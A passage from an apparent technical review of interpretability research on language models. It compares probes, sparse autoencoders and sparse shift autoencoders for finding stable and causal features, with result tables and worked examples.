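| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same → new language | gpt-oss, same → new language |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
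| Ordinary probe | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.77 → 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing was significantly better than the best non-causal method after the shift. Probes on random subspaces of the same size did much worse, so the advantage did not come from using fewer dimensions. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better. Confidence was the most stable predictor for both models but also the least accurate.

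The advantage did not extend reliably to a new kind of programming task. When predictors for Qwen3-Coder were trained on algorithmic puzzles and tested on practical tasks, every trained method performed slightly below chance. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the learned subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. Yet a probe on that subspace predicted whether the verdict was correct no better than a probe on a random subspace.

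### Features that recur without being causes

The converse question is whether stability can reveal which features are causal. Many studies of it use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖a − decode(encode(a))‖² + λ × (the sum of the absolute values in encode(a))

where a is the list of activations. The second term pushes most entries of the code to zero. Researchers call each entry a feature and often name it after the text that activates it.

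*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that make a model start translating, in four settings with different combinations of source, target and instruction language. To pass, a feature had to activate in more than 60% of cases, and removing it had to push the activations in a consistent direction. In Gemma 2, 22 features passed in all four settings. The researchers then doubled or removed each one and measured translation quality on the COMET scale.

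Only one feature had robust effects on translation. Doubling it improved quality in all 23 language settings tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and removing it reduced quality in all of them. For English to Chinese, doubling the feature cut the share of outputs that were not translations from 36% to 22%, while removing it raised the share to 53%. The same search in Gemma 3 also found 22 recurring features, and again only one had robust effects.

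This is what we would expect if causes are stable but much else is stable too. Recurrence did help narrow the search. Of 20 further features that passed in the English-to-Chinese setting but not in all four, none had an effect close to that of the switch. Some of the other 21 recurring features changed the output considerably, though not as a switch would. Doubling one of them made most translations worse, and so did removing it. The experiments changed one feature at a time, so they could have missed effects that need several features together.

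*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more direct counterexample, in which the more stable indicators of truth were worse for controlling the model. The paper separates directions that indicate truthfulness in every domain from those that do so in only one. Steering a model along most of the domain-specific directions made it more truthful, while steering along the shared ones made it less so.

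*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) found that the directions with a strong effect on the output differ between contexts, so an intervention in one context does not show that a feature is causal in another. Restricting probes to the directions with a strong effect improved steering by 17% to 118% and made the probes only 3% worse at detecting concepts.

### When the stable feature is a verbal cue

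*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined candidate reasoning features, which activate more on text containing reasoning than on other text. Text containing reasoning also contains characteristic words, such as "wait" or "therefore". Inserting a few words or short phrases into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

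A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

The paper's theory explains why a sparse autoencoder may prefer the cue. Suppose that reasoning produces the activation

h = a × cue + b × g

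where the cue always points in the same direction, while g varies between texts and is spread over 100 other directions. The sparsity penalty shrinks the component in each direction by λ/2 and removes any that are smaller than this. If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size and g keeps only about 1%. The method thus tends to keep the simple, stable correlate and discard the varied activity that goes with it.

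This is a problem for finding reasoning through stability, but the features can still affect the model's output without improving its reasoning. In a small test, strengthening three of them lowered accuracy on science questions from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The criteria were also strict, and Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread across many features.

Even a feature with the right meaning can be unstable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse-autoencoder features with logistic regression on the activations, using eight datasets with a distribution shift. The sparse-autoencoder probes often generalised worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French text, where it did not activate on the translated phrase.

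Removing apparently irrelevant features helped only a little, so spurious features were not the main problem. The study is evidence against assuming that features with clear meanings are stable. It did not test which features were causal, so it is not evidence against the stability of causal features. Joshi and colleagues see the failure as an identification problem, because the training data did not determine which features would generalise. For instance, English examples alone cannot distinguish a feature for the concept of a living room from one for the English phrase "living room".

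### Sparse shift autoencoders

One response is to learn from the differences between paired texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs that differ in several unknown concepts, but not all. In one pair, a pretty, pink, round, matte frame becomes an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. The description, colour and texture change, while the shape and object stay the same.

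The method subtracts the activations for one text from those for the other. If the model represents concepts linearly, each concept has its own direction, and the difference is

d = the sum, over the concepts that changed, of (amount of change × direction of the concept)

The unchanged concepts cancel out. An autoencoder then learns to minimise

E‖d − decode(encode(d))‖², with E[number of non-zero entries in encode(d)] ≤ β

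where β limits how many concepts change in an average pair. This is a minimal-shift criterion, because among accurate descriptions of the differences it selects one in which few things change. It resembles sparse mechanism shift, but counts changed concepts instead of changed mechanisms, and uses pairs in place of environment labels.

Suppose one third of pairs differ only in language, one third only in tone, and one third in both, by varying amounts. Describing them by language and tone takes an average of 4/3 changes per pair. Describing them by the sum and difference of the two takes two changes, because a change in either concept changes both the sum and the difference. The sparser description is correct here, but if language and tone always changed together, both descriptions would take two changes and the method could not choose between them.

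The theorem states that the method recovers every concept that varies within pairs, except for the order and scale of the concepts, if:

- the model represents concepts linearly
- the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent
- the observed changes span all these directions
- for each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in every other concept
- the amounts of change vary continuously
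- the autoencoder has one entry per varying concept, and β equals the true average number of changes.

Without the condition that concepts change by continuous amounts, the sparsest description can be wrong. Suppose language and tone can each change only by +1 or −1. When both change, either the sum or the difference of the two changes is zero, so the blended description needs only one change instead of two. If more than half of the pairs differ in both concepts and the rest differ in one, the blended description is sparser on average than the correct one.

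Joshi and colleagues say that in practice any two texts drawn at random from a dataset can be paired. Random pairs contain no more information than the pooled texts, since we could form them after shuffling the dataset, so identification depends entirely on the assumptions about linearity and sparse change. Deliberately matched pairs, such as a word and its translation, do add information.

Tests on Gemma-2-2B measured how strongly the learned entries correlated with the true concepts, where 1 is perfect:

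| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe trained with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's largest gain was on the artificial data with correlated concepts, the kind of problem it was designed for. On two of the three more realistic datasets, it was hardly better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

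Each recovered direction can also serve as a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change one concept. A vector for translating English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, judged by whether the edited activations pointed in the same direction as those for the real translation. In a test on generated text, a gender vector produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than a vector from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The method found the gender vector without labels but did not identify which concept it represented, so the researchers used gender labels to choose it.

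The experiments did not fully meet the conditions of the theorem. The number of concepts in real text is unknown, so the autoencoders had as many entries as the model had activations, and the training penalised the size of the entries instead of counting them. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of entries beyond the number of varying concepts, steering became more accurate, but the match with the true concepts became much worse. Accurate steering is therefore not enough to show that the method has identified the right concepts.
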